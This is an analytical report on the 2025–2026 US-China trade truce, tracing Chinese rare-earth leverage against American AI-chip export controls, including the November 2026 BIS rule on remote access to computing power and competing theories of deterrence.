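Huawei published a three-year plan for its Ascend processors in September 2025. The announced speeds imply a TPP of about 8,000 for the Ascend 950 (due in 2026), 16,000 for the 960 (late 2027) and 32,000 for the 970 (late 2028). The 960 would match Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, and the 970 would come close to the B200, which followed within about a year. If Huawei keeps to its plan, the 960 and 970 will arrive three and a half to four years after their Nvidia equivalents.

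Quantity is a bigger problem than speed. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025 McGuire estimated that Huawei's production for the year equaled about 5 percent of Nvidia's in total computing power, and he forecast 4 percent for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027. McGuire is a prominent supporter of export controls, and any such estimate depends on SMIC's output of usable chips, which is secret. The percentages fall because Nvidia is growing faster, not because Huawei is making less.

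Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. One of its systems connects 384 processors and can outperform Nvidia's smaller systems, though it uses far more electricity. China has enough power to make this workable, but it has to make more chips as a result. High prices and large orders for Nvidia hardware in autumn 2026 indicate that domestic supply was still short.

### Memory, tools and rented computing power

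Memory limits both how many AI chips China can make and how well they perform. Since the American controls of December 2024, Huawei has had to rely on old stockpiles of high-bandwidth memory, smuggled parts and Chinese production. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, planned to begin producing the HBM3 generation in 2026, about four years after SK Hynix of South Korea. Huawei planned a memory bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second for the first version of the Ascend 950, a third of the H200's and less than half of the H20's. A second version, due at the end of 2026, was supposed to reach 4,000.

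Chipmaking tools will probably take longest to replace. The most advanced plants print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML makes and that China has never been able to buy. SMIC gets similar results from older machines by exposing each layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that could generate the light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would come later, since ASML needed almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

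The Chinese government is creating a market for domestic suppliers during the truce. A Reuters list of measures Beijing had introduced since Busan includes two that do this (Chu, 2026). Guidance issued in November 2025 requires new data centres that have received state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Since December, chipmakers that add capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese companies. Reuters reported at the time that officials relaxed this requirement for advanced production lines, where Chinese tools are not yet good enough. The rule therefore speeds up the replacement of foreign tools mainly in plants that make older chips, where the affiliates rule mattered most.

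These requirements resemble the Pentagon's ban on Chinese magnets. Both governments are making their own buyers accept worse or more expensive goods so that local suppliers can grow. China began earlier and can apply the policy to a much larger part of the economy.

Chinese companies have also rented access to chips they could not buy. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where foreign owners could legally install Nvidia's best chips. Renting gave them better hardware than they could get at home but left them exposed to American rules on remote access, which BIS tightened in November 2026.

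### China's new legal powers

Most of the other measures on Chu's list increase the pressure China can put on others. On 7 April 2026 the State Council issued supply chain security regulations allowing officials to investigate and act against foreign countries and companies that "adopt discriminatory measures" harmful to China's supply chains. Regulations of 13 April authorise countermeasures against states that apply their laws unlawfully outside their territory. According to Xinhua, the 13 April regulations could cover export controls that rely on de minimis thresholds, as some of BIS's do.

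If the affiliates rule came back, the April regulations would give Chinese officials a firmer legal basis for punishing foreign companies that obeyed it. MOFCOM made a similar threat in May 2025 over the Ascend guidance. The supply chain regulations might also discourage companies from dropping Chinese suppliers, depending on what officials count as discriminatory. China had not yet shown how strictly it would apply them.

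Beijing was also considering a new chokepoint. In April, officials held early talks with makers of solar panel equipment about limiting exports of their best technology to the United States. China makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panel components.

China also used rare earths against Japan during the truce. It tightened its controls in January 2026 and in February banned dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations that it said supplied the military. China kept its promises to Washington only on the suspended rules, which let it continue using the April licensing regime elsewhere. But this gave Japan and other allies another reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China.

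### Which dependence is shrinking faster

| Dependence | Estimate | Range of dates | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US on Chinese light rare earths | Alternative supplies or near self-sufficiency | Late 2027 to 2030 | Trump; Bessent; Reuters analysis of IEA data (Vinachem) |
| US military on Chinese samarium | 120 tonnes a year from one company, enough for current needs | 2027 to 2028 | Phoenix Tailings (Tang and colleagues) |
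| US and allies on Chinese magnets | More US plants by 2028, but a shortfall outside China in 2035 | 2028 to after 2035 | US companies (观察者网); IEA |
| US and allies on Chinese dysprosium and terbium | 91% reliance in 2030; mines outside China meet 29% of car and wind demand in 2035 | After 2035 | Benchmark and CRU (Onstad and colleagues) |
| China on Nvidia's speed | H200 level, then nearly B200 level | Late 2027 to late 2028, by when Nvidia will have moved on | Huawei |
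| China on the quantity of computing power | 4% of Nvidia's total in 2026, 2% in 2027 | No date for catching up | McGuire |
| China on advanced lithography | First working chips from a Chinese machine | 2028 to 2030, with mass production later | Chinese government; people close to the project (Reuters) |

The United States appears to be reducing its dependence faster than China. The United States and its allies already know how to refine rare earths and make magnets, and their main obstacles are cost, equipment and ore. China has to reproduce a machine that only one company has built, while its competitors keep improving their own. The United States could be much less vulnerable by 2028 for light rare earths and for weapons.

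The American lead is smaller than this suggests, because a shortage of any one ingredient can stop a factory. On present forecasts, China could still halt a carmaker's production in 2030 by withholding dysprosium or terbium. China already faces most of the American restrictions on chips, so further restrictions would slow its AI companies but would rarely stop them within weeks, whereas a magnet shortage can stop an assembly line that quickly.

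Both timetables could be wrong by several years. American projects often run late. Ucore, a refining company backed by the Pentagon, planned to start in 2025 and now expects partial production in 2027 at the earliest. If MP Materials and Iluka are delayed as long, dependence on Chinese dysprosium will hardly have changed by the end of the decade. The Chinese dates are even less certain, because Huawei and SMIC publish little about their chip output, and the lithography prototype became public only months after engineers finished it.

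## September to December 2026: the truce is extended and new compute controls are issued

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on 23 September 2026 for a three-day state visit, less than seven weeks before the paired suspensions were due to end. Trump met him at the airbase, and Bessent announced that the two sides had agreed to extend the truce. ChinaTechNews.com's *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026) reported that the Chinese embassy had no immediate comment and that Xi's written statement on arrival did not mention a trade deal.

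The extension ran only to 10 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *US-China Extend Trade Truce* (2026). Desrochers, Kine and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's do-no-harm summit with Xi*, saw few signs of a breakthrough from the visit on critical minerals, farm trade or technology. Open Magazine reported that the two governments started talks on AI and proposed a $60 billion package of reciprocal tariff cuts, which they had still not settled in early November.

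Greer told Bloomberg Television in November that the two countries had earlier agreed on two six-month extensions, but chose two months after the September meeting because of concerns about compliance. EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026) has the fullest account of the interview. Desrochers and colleagues emphasised the US midterm elections of 3 November, since the deal kept relations with China stable until well after the vote. But a six-month extension would have done that too, so the elections explain why Washington wanted an extension but not why it wanted a short one. Greer's explanation fits better, though it also served his interests as a negotiator trying to get more rare earths out of China.

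### The paired extensions of 9 November

BIS filed its part of the extension on 5 November and published it on 9 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) is as uninformative as the original stay. It gives no reason for the delay, does not mention China, and again leaves the public comments on the affiliates rule for a later rule-making.

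On 6 November, Bessent and Greer told He Lifeng that China had to carry out the Busan terms immediately, above all on rare earths, other critical minerals and farm purchases, according to Gulf Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent also raised unspecified "recent Chinese actions". BIS had filed the extension the day before, so the warning was about January rather than the deadline a few days away.

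On the Chinese side, He expressed "serious concern" about recent US trade restrictions. The day before the call, MOFCOM had said that China would buy more American farm goods only if both sides carried out the tariff cuts.

AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November MOFCOM extended its suspension of the October rules to 10 January, in a short statement that gave no other details. China also extended other suspensions of tariffs and countermeasures that day. The two governments' dates therefore still matched, and for one week neither issued a major new control.

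### Huang's resignation and the timing of the rule

On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that he had admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. AsiaOne reported that US intelligence believed she was a Chinese spy. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) said the defeat and the scandal together strengthened those in Washington who wanted tighter measures on China.

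Four days after the resignation, BIS released the remote access rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. It probably was the first, but officials did not devise it in four days, since BIS had first asked cloud companies about customer checks in October 2023. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing the rule, which could help it answer criticism. Congress was considering a bill to address part of the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* had described cloud access as a path of least resistance for restricted companies that wanted high-end chips.

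Some provisions may have been late additions. Morrison Foerster told clients in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that some of the changes had been generally expected but others had not. Most likely, a rule the administration had been slow to finish became politically useful in the second week of November.

### Why renting had been legal

BIS's export rules govern the movement of goods, software and technology. When a company in Shanghai rents computing power in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia and the company receives only the results. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it could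 not buy unless the seller had a licence.

Renting computing power overseas had become important for China by 2026. The Straits Times reported a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that overseas rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. If that forecast is roughly right, the remote access rule affects far more of China's AI computing than the affiliates rule, which had added little to the controls on the best chips.

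### What data centres now need a licence for

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) does not treat renting as an export. It controls the chips according to what their owner will do with them. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. BIS set the threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, because an executive order told agencies to use that term.)

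Suppose a data centre operator in Finland orders 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and has agreed to rent them all to a company in Shanghai. A seller who knows about the agreement needs a licence before shipping them. If the operator finds its Chinese customer only after the chips have arrived, the operator needs the licence. The same rules would apply if the operator rented the chips to the Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore, because BIS looks at the ultimate parent.

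Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

- BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as if they were one.
- The rule still applies when someone has built the American chips into a foreign-made product, however small their share of its value.
- Data centres, chip exporters and foundries have to investigate whether customers have direct or indirect owners in the restricted countries.

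A Chinese company could still rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work for running trained models for separate groups of users.

BIS will decide applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to Chinese companies that want to own advanced chips outside China. Under these policies, a Chinese firm that wants H200s in Malaysia has a better chance of approval if it rents them, though BIS has not yet shown how it will use its discretion.

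The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show shoppers and social media users. BIS reasoned that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could benefit ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the biggest Chinese renters, because social media and online retail are their main businesses. It may be hard to police because the same chips can be switched from running a recommender system to training a language model.

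The new control appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips are not exported. The bill in Congress addresses that case. Wiley concluded that BIS had considerably narrowed its old position on cloud computing but had not entirely overturned it.

### The threshold in chips

The H100 has the same processing power as the later H200, so its TPP is also about 15,800. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips.

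| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 | Servers with eight chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 | 95 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 334 | 42 |

The limit would allow even fewer chips if they were newer and faster, because BIS set it as a fixed amount of computing power.

This is a low limit for a large AI company. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in mainland China, with a TPP of about 158 million each, or 13 times the threshold. A university laboratory or a small start-up could rent all it needed without coming near 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster listed the threshold and the method of adding up computing power among the main points on which companies should send comments to BIS.

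### The 90-day period

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat is weaker than a fine but could do the business more harm, because a data centre that cannot buy new American chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

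According to Morrison Foerster, the BIS rule also makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions might therefore have to worry about its old contracts as well as its future ones.

### Five more countries and a tighter test for foundries

A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS described these as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Sales to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this country requirement, but not from the rest of the rule, if the seller files reports. A seller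 can therefore supply an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, unless it knows that the company will rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of the data centre's capacity to Chinese firms.

BIS also warned governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and listed import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system among the possible consequences. Penalizing Malaysia would be awkward for the United States because Lynas refines heavy rare earths there and the two countries signed a minerals agreement in October 2025.

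The third part concerns foundries and packaging companies, which make and package chips to other companies' designs. A foundry may not know what a customer's chip is for. Under an earlier BIS rule, these companies must presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer BIS has not approved is a data centre chip under the strictest control. The November rule removes some of the ways to overcome this presumption when the designer, or its parent, is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips. BIS wanted more oversight of companies in those places when they have advanced chips made in third countries. The change also affects designers in the five newly added countries, even if they have no connection to China.

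BIS formally repealed the worldwide chip rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so licence requirements still cover chips made abroad with American technology.

### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the National Security Council and the Treasury had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The release is dated 15 November, but other accounts agree that BIS issued the rule on the 16th.

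BIS did not explain why it drew attention to this. It may have wanted to show that the White House backed the rule, or to distance itself from the rule. Reuters' sources had described the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, as reluctant to act against Chinese companies since late 2025.

Whatever the motive, the statement matters to the dispute with China because Bessent, who runs the Treasury, was one of the two lead negotiators of the truce. BIS may have issued the affiliates rule in September 2025 without coordinating with the negotiators, but Bessent's own department wrote the new rule in November 2026. Greer told Bloomberg that officials had taken their disagreements over the controls through a process that could go up to the president, and that he, Bessent and Lutnick were now aligned.

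### China's threat and the Shenzhen summit

On 17 November, a MOFCOM spokesperson responded by accusing the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The spokesperson said the rule deviated from the consensus between the two presidents, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way". The spokesperson also called for consultation, and did not name a specific countermeasure or set a date.

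The two governments never published a joint text, and neither ruled out new chip controls in its announcements from Busan, so it is hard to judge whether the rule broke the truce. Greer argued that the United States was only closing loopholes. Chinese buyers could still get the chips they had been allowed to buy before, through licensing, and the controls applied to 20 to 25 countries. He thought any Chinese retaliation would be disproportionate, but said some response would not be unusual.

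American officials had defended the affiliates rule in much the same way, and the argument has the same weakness. Chinese companies and their suppliers had built a large business that relied on BIS's old opinions, and much of it needed a licence from 19 November. The case for calling the rule a breach is weaker, because it depends on what Trump and Xi told each other in private.

The rule took effect two days after MOFCOM's warning, the same day Trump met Xi at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, and the two held a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin that Trump had pushed for. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed AI, trade and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. According to AsiaOne, China's official account did not mention the truce, rare earths, chip controls or Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit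 Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) noted that the meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

Analysts disagreed about how to judge such an empty result. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Reuters that the United States had gained nothing strategically, but Rogers Pay of Trivium China thought that simply holding the truce together was a significant step so soon after the midterms and the Huang scandal. Pay's view seems fairer for that week, because the new chip rule could easily have spoiled the meeting and neither leader let that happen.

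### The American conditions for a longer truce

The day after the summit, Greer told Bloomberg Television that another extension of the truce depended largely on whether rare earths arrived in the "volume and pace" that the United States needed, EconoTimes reported. The two sides had not agreed on an extension in Shenzhen, but he expected shipments to rise and both sides to create the conditions for one. He said the next extension could be longer than two months if Washington saw progress.

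Greer, who had complained to the Senate in July about the pace of shipments, did not specify a tonnage. Without a number, the administration can call almost any result satisfactory or unsatisfactory. This helps it in negotiations but gives China little to aim for. Greer said Xi had at least acknowledged that China needed to respond to American requests about rare earth licences.

Greer said China was also seeking full implementation of a "30 for 30" tariff arrangement, presumably the $60 billion package proposed in September. He said the United States had made about half of its tariff cuts and China had not completed its own, and he expected both countries to finish by the end of the year.

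Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China had learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once and would do it "step by step". Holding something back leaves China with leverage if Washington takes a harder line. If Shen is right, Greer's demand for full delivery before a long extension conflicts with China's reason for delivering slowly.

### The pause on gallium, germanium and antimony

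China's suspension of its December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials was due to expire on 27 November. MOFCOM could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire, but on 24 November it extended it by two months, to 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, the trade researcher, described the extension to Global Times as "continued goodwill and flexibility".

Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing 737-8 aircraft, Boeing's largest from a Chinese airline since 2017. By then Nvidia had reinstated Huang as chief executive, after Trump lobbied the company to do so. The Straits Times found no evidence that these events were connected. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it early as a message to Trump. He called Trump's support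 for Huang "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that the president still believed in selling them technology.

Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai rejected the idea that China was rewarding Huang's return. He thought China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce and retained "a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further". Zhou told the newspaper that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, that different American agencies had "different practices", and that China's response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. The remark about agencies was generous, since BIS had said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but it let Beijing object to the rule without blaming Trump.

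Xi also had domestic reasons to want calm. He is widely expected to win a fourth term at the Communist Party congress in 2027, and a purge of senior officials was still under way.

The extension conceded little, because the 2023 licence requirement remained and MOFCOM could prolong the pause without supplying much more metal. Even so, MOFCOM passed up an easy chance to retaliate, and by 25 November it had not announced any of the countermeasures it had threatened.

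### The dates ahead

In early December, the next chance to settle the truce was the upcoming G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reported that an extension was not expected before the summit. The summit would be the fourth meeting between Trump and Xi in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami |
| By the end of December 2026 | Results of a US trade investigation into manufacturing overcapacity, which could bring new tariffs |
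| 10 January 2027 | Suspensions of the affiliates rule and the October rules end |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the remote access rule close |
| 27 January 2027 | Suspension of China's mineral ban ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centre services need a licence |

The trade investigation could disrupt the talks before the truce runs out, although people familiar with it told The Straits Times that any new tariffs would not raise the overall rate above the level agreed with China. The administration was also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models.

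China will have to decide about the truce before it knows how strictly BIS will enforce the remote access rule. The 90-day period for existing services ends more than five weeks after 10 January, and BIS could still change the threshold in response to comments. If Zhou is right that China's response depends on the damage to its companies, Beijing has a reason to prefer another short extension. Washington also has a reason to prefer one, as long as it is waiting for more rare earths.

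## Whether mutual chokepoints deter new compute controls or only postpone them

BIS issued the remote access rule during the truce, and by 25 November 2026 China had threatened countermeasures but taken none. Analysts had been arguing for more than a year about how much such threats matter. Some believed the two chokepoints would restrain both governments for years, while others thought each side was only waiting until it needed the other less. Still others thought China had more leverage, and some gave more weight to politics in Washington than to China's threats.

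### Mutual vulnerability

*Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026) makes the fullest argument that the standoff deters both sides. It compares the standoff to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because the other could still destroy it. China can deter the United States without matching its power, as long as it can do harm that Washington would rather avoid. Natalucci and Rebucci expect several years of "unstable stability", with flare-ups that end when both sides back down. The balance would fail if the United States no longer needed Chinese rare earths, or if China could make chips as good as the West's. Until then, they expect the rivalry to move into subsidies, technical standards and pressure on third countries.

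They also test whether only the United States had an effective weapon. If so, China would give way or retaliate symbolically, and companies would talk only about American policy. They find that China matched American escalation in 2025, and both governments then de-escalated but kept their rules on the books. They also counted references to export restrictions in company earnings calls. American restrictions dominated these references until late 2024, but by the end of 2025 the gap between references to American and Chinese restrictions had shrunk to single-digit percentage points.

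This is good evidence that China could hurt the United States, but weaker evidence that fear of being hurt stops new controls, because earnings calls only show what executives are worried about. The exchange at Busan reversed a rule that BIS had already issued, which is compellence, so it is weak evidence about rules BIS had not yet written. The sanctions and blacklistings that Washington shelved afterwards are better evidence of deterrence.

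Some Chinese commentary makes a similar argument. An October 2025 opinion article from CGTN (2025), the English-language arm of China's state broadcaster, called chips and rare earths "countervailing tools" and argued that mutual dependence can restrain conflict. China-US Focus' *From Edgy Truce to Tricky Détente* (2025) forecast a potentially durable détente based on economic deterrence. It appeared on 10 October 2025, the day Trump threatened the 100 percent tariff. Both governments had known since the spring how badly they could hurt each other, but they still escalated that autumn.

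### Buying time

Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* considers a lasting improvement in relations, a hard split, and a period in which both leaders "buy time and build insulation". It judges the third most likely. In that scenario, each leader avoids moves that would provoke strong retaliation and uses the calm to reduce his country's dependence. Whoever does this faster will be freer to act later. Sinolytics' *U.S. and China* also argues that both sides have an interest in buying time.

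Joe Mazur of the consultancy Trivium China told Inside Retail that Beijing hoped for a longer truce but was following the logic of "if you want peace, prepare for war". The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, said the original one-year pause gave the United States and its allies time to develop other sources of minerals, but also gave Huawei and other Chinese developers time to stockpile chips and find workarounds.

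Analysts who think mutual chokepoints create stable deterrence and those who think they only buy time both expect calm while the dependence lasts. They disagree about what happens as it shrinks, so one year of truce cannot settle the argument. Replacing rare earths may not end the standoff, because both sides have other leverage. The Sun (Malaysia) pointed out in August 2025 that Washington could also restrict aircraft parts or impose financial sanctions, and that China could make it harder for Apple and Nvidia to operate there.

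### Who holds the advantage

UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, argues that time favours China. It describes American chokepoints, built on high technology, as fragile, and Chinese ones, built on "grubby industrial processes", as extremely durable. A complete supply chain from mine to magnet takes 10 to 15 years to build, so Beijing could suspend its October rules without giving up much leverage. *Dismantling China’s Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer, 2026), a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the April 2025 cut-off drastically weakened the United States and Europe in their dealings with China and that they had not recovered.

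The argument that mutual chokepoints deter new compute controls rests largely on speed. Magnet shortages can stop factories within weeks, while chip controls work over years, so an American president feels Chinese retaliation well before he sees the benefit of a new control.

Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing how long each side's leverage would last if fully used. Camba calls China's rare earth leverage a "single-use weapon" because a cut-off raises prices and alarms governments, which brings new mines and refineries into business. American chip controls, by contrast, stay effective as Nvidia and its suppliers bring out better products. Camba also considers the Chinese weapon imprecise because a ban disrupts China's own market. The Chinese benchmark price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide rose about 40 percent in August 2025 after a shipment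 disruption.

The argument about precision has not held up well. During the truce China kept yttrium from American buyers while selling Europe more magnets than usual, and it made gallium scarce abroad without raising the price at home. Camba also treats leaks in the American controls as small, citing an estimate that smuggled chips made up 6 to 10 percent of China's AI computing capacity in 2024. But until November 2026 the controls leaked far more than Camba allowed, because Chinese companies could also legally rent chips remotely, which the estimate leaves out. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), put this remote access at as much as a quarter of Chinese companies' computing power.

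Camba is more convincing about the long run, at least for light rare earths, and concedes that dysprosium and terbium will be slower to replace. The United States probably has the advantage in a contest that lasts a decade, but China's probable advantage in a crisis that lasts months matters more to a BIS official deciding whether to publish a rule next week.

### Politics in Washington

Another view is that new controls appear when their supporters gain influence in Washington. Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated the China Hawks* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huang's fall gave new momentum to officials who wanted tighter limits on business with China. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reported that members of Congress were using the scandal to push three bills to restrict technology exports. The title of the American Enterprise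 Institute commentary *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) sums up this view. The commentary's summary adds that the main question for Chinese technology companies is whether Huang's support for their AI ambitions returns with him.

The pressure for a rule on remote access long predated the scandal, which at most explains the timing. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department power over access through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq lists two Republicans and two Democrats as backers of the Senate version. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that the administration was already working on its own rule.

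### A model of the American decision

A simple model makes it easier to see where these accounts disagree. Suppose Washington is considering a new control. Let V be the control's value to the officials deciding, including any political benefit. Let p be the chance that the control provokes Chinese retaliation, and C the cost of that retaliation to the United States. Washington holds back when

V < p × C

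The figures below are invented to illustrate the model, and the amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Case | Value (V) | Chance (p) | Cost (C) | Expected cost (p × C) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40% | 80 | 32 | Hold back |
| New mines and stockpiles halve the cost | 20 | 40% | 40 | 16 | Issue |
| Retaliation becomes half as likely | 20 | 20% | 80 | 16 | Issue |
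| The control becomes twice as valuable | 40 | 40% | 80 | 32 | Issue |
| A minor control, with a weaker threat | 5 | 20% | 40 | 8 | Hold back |

At the starting point, Washington expects that acting would lose it 32 and gain it 20, so it waits. A change in any one of the three terms can reverse that decision. The last row shows that even a weakened threat can stop a measure Washington values little, so the threat may keep stopping minor measures after it no longer stops major ones.

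The model also distinguishes deterrence from delay. Suppose replacement supply lowers C by 10 a year. The expected cost then falls by 4 a year, from 32 to 20 after three years, when it equals the value of the control. Washington issues the control soon afterwards, so China has delayed it by about three years.

But V, the value of the control, can also fall during the wait. If Chinese companies stockpile chips and find other suppliers, V might fall by 4 a year too. The expected cost would then stay 12 above V until the control was worth nothing, and Washington would never issue it, so the delay would be permanent. Whether the threat of retaliation deters new controls or only postpones them therefore depends partly on which falls faster, the cost of Chinese retaliation or the value of the American control.

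Stockpiles could lower C sooner than mines can. Camba reports that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid cars, enough to outlast a shortage like the one in spring 2025.

The model treats Washington as a single decision-maker, although BIS, the Treasury and the president may each value a control differently. It also treats retaliation as random, although China chooses whether to retaliate and has to consider what Washington would do next.

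### The predictions and November 2026

Brookings stated its prediction directly, and Natalucci and Rebucci described the general pattern they expected. The other two predictions below follow from each position's claims.

| Position | Expected in November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stable deterrence | Both sides extend their suspensions and avoid major new controls | Both extended, but BIS issued a major compute control a week later |
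| Buying time | Both extend, and neither provokes the other before it has substitutes | Both extended, but the new rule came long before the United States had substitutes |
| China has the upper hand | Washington holds back, or China quickly makes it retreat | Washington acted, and China had not retaliated by 25 November |
| US domestic politics | New controls follow changes in Washington, whatever China threatens | The rule followed the midterms and Huang's resignation, but Washington kept the affiliates rule suspended |

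The strict version of stable deterrence did worst, because it would have ruled out a measure as large as the remote access rule. Natalucci and Rebucci's version allows for flare-ups, so the rule does not refute it, but a theory that allows for flare-ups followed by de-escalation is compatible with almost any outcome short of a complete break. The de-escalation had also not happened by late November, since neither BIS's rule nor China's threat had been withdrawn.

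The prediction that both sides would buy time was right about the extension and partly wrong about the rule. If Washington had been waiting for substitutes, it would probably have waited longer, because replacements for Chinese dysprosium and terbium are still years away. In the model, C had fallen only a little, so a change in V or p better explains the decision to act.

The value of the control and the risk of retaliation had probably both changed. Chinese companies were renting more computing power, which made the control more valuable, and the scandal added a political benefit. Retaliation may also have looked less likely, because Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen in three days and China wanted American tariff cuts. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* had predicted that meetings between the leaders would steady the relationship, and the summit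 may have given Washington some protection from retaliation.

The events of June may have had a similar effect. China imposed restrictions on ten American companies in retaliation for a Pentagon blacklist. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) described this as a tit-for-tat move. American officials could have concluded that China would answer a new measure in proportion and keep the worldwide October rules suspended.

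The view that China has the upper hand has some support, because China was still using its April licensing regime to restrict American supplies, without announcing anything new. But if that advantage were decisive, the Treasury should have been one of the departments least likely to write a rule that China was bound to oppose, because Bessent had negotiated the truce and knew how much harm another shortage would do.

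Domestic politics best explains the date of the new rule, but it explains much less well why the administration left the affiliates rule suspended. Ending that suspension early would have been an easy way to look tough on China, since the text was already written and had support in both parties. One month and one new rule are too little evidence to eliminate any of the four positions, but they count against the idea that a Chinese threat can block American compute controls in general.

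### Which measures the threat covers

If China's threat was meant to prevent every major new compute control, the remote access rule shows that deterrence failed. MOFCOM's complaint that the rule broke with the presidents' consensus suggests that Beijing saw the threat roughly this way. But no published promise covered rented computing power, whereas the two governments had openly agreed to suspend the affiliates rule in exchange for suspending the October rules. Washington could therefore be nearly certain that restoring the affiliates rule would bring back the October rules, but it could only guess how Beijing would respond to the remote access rule.

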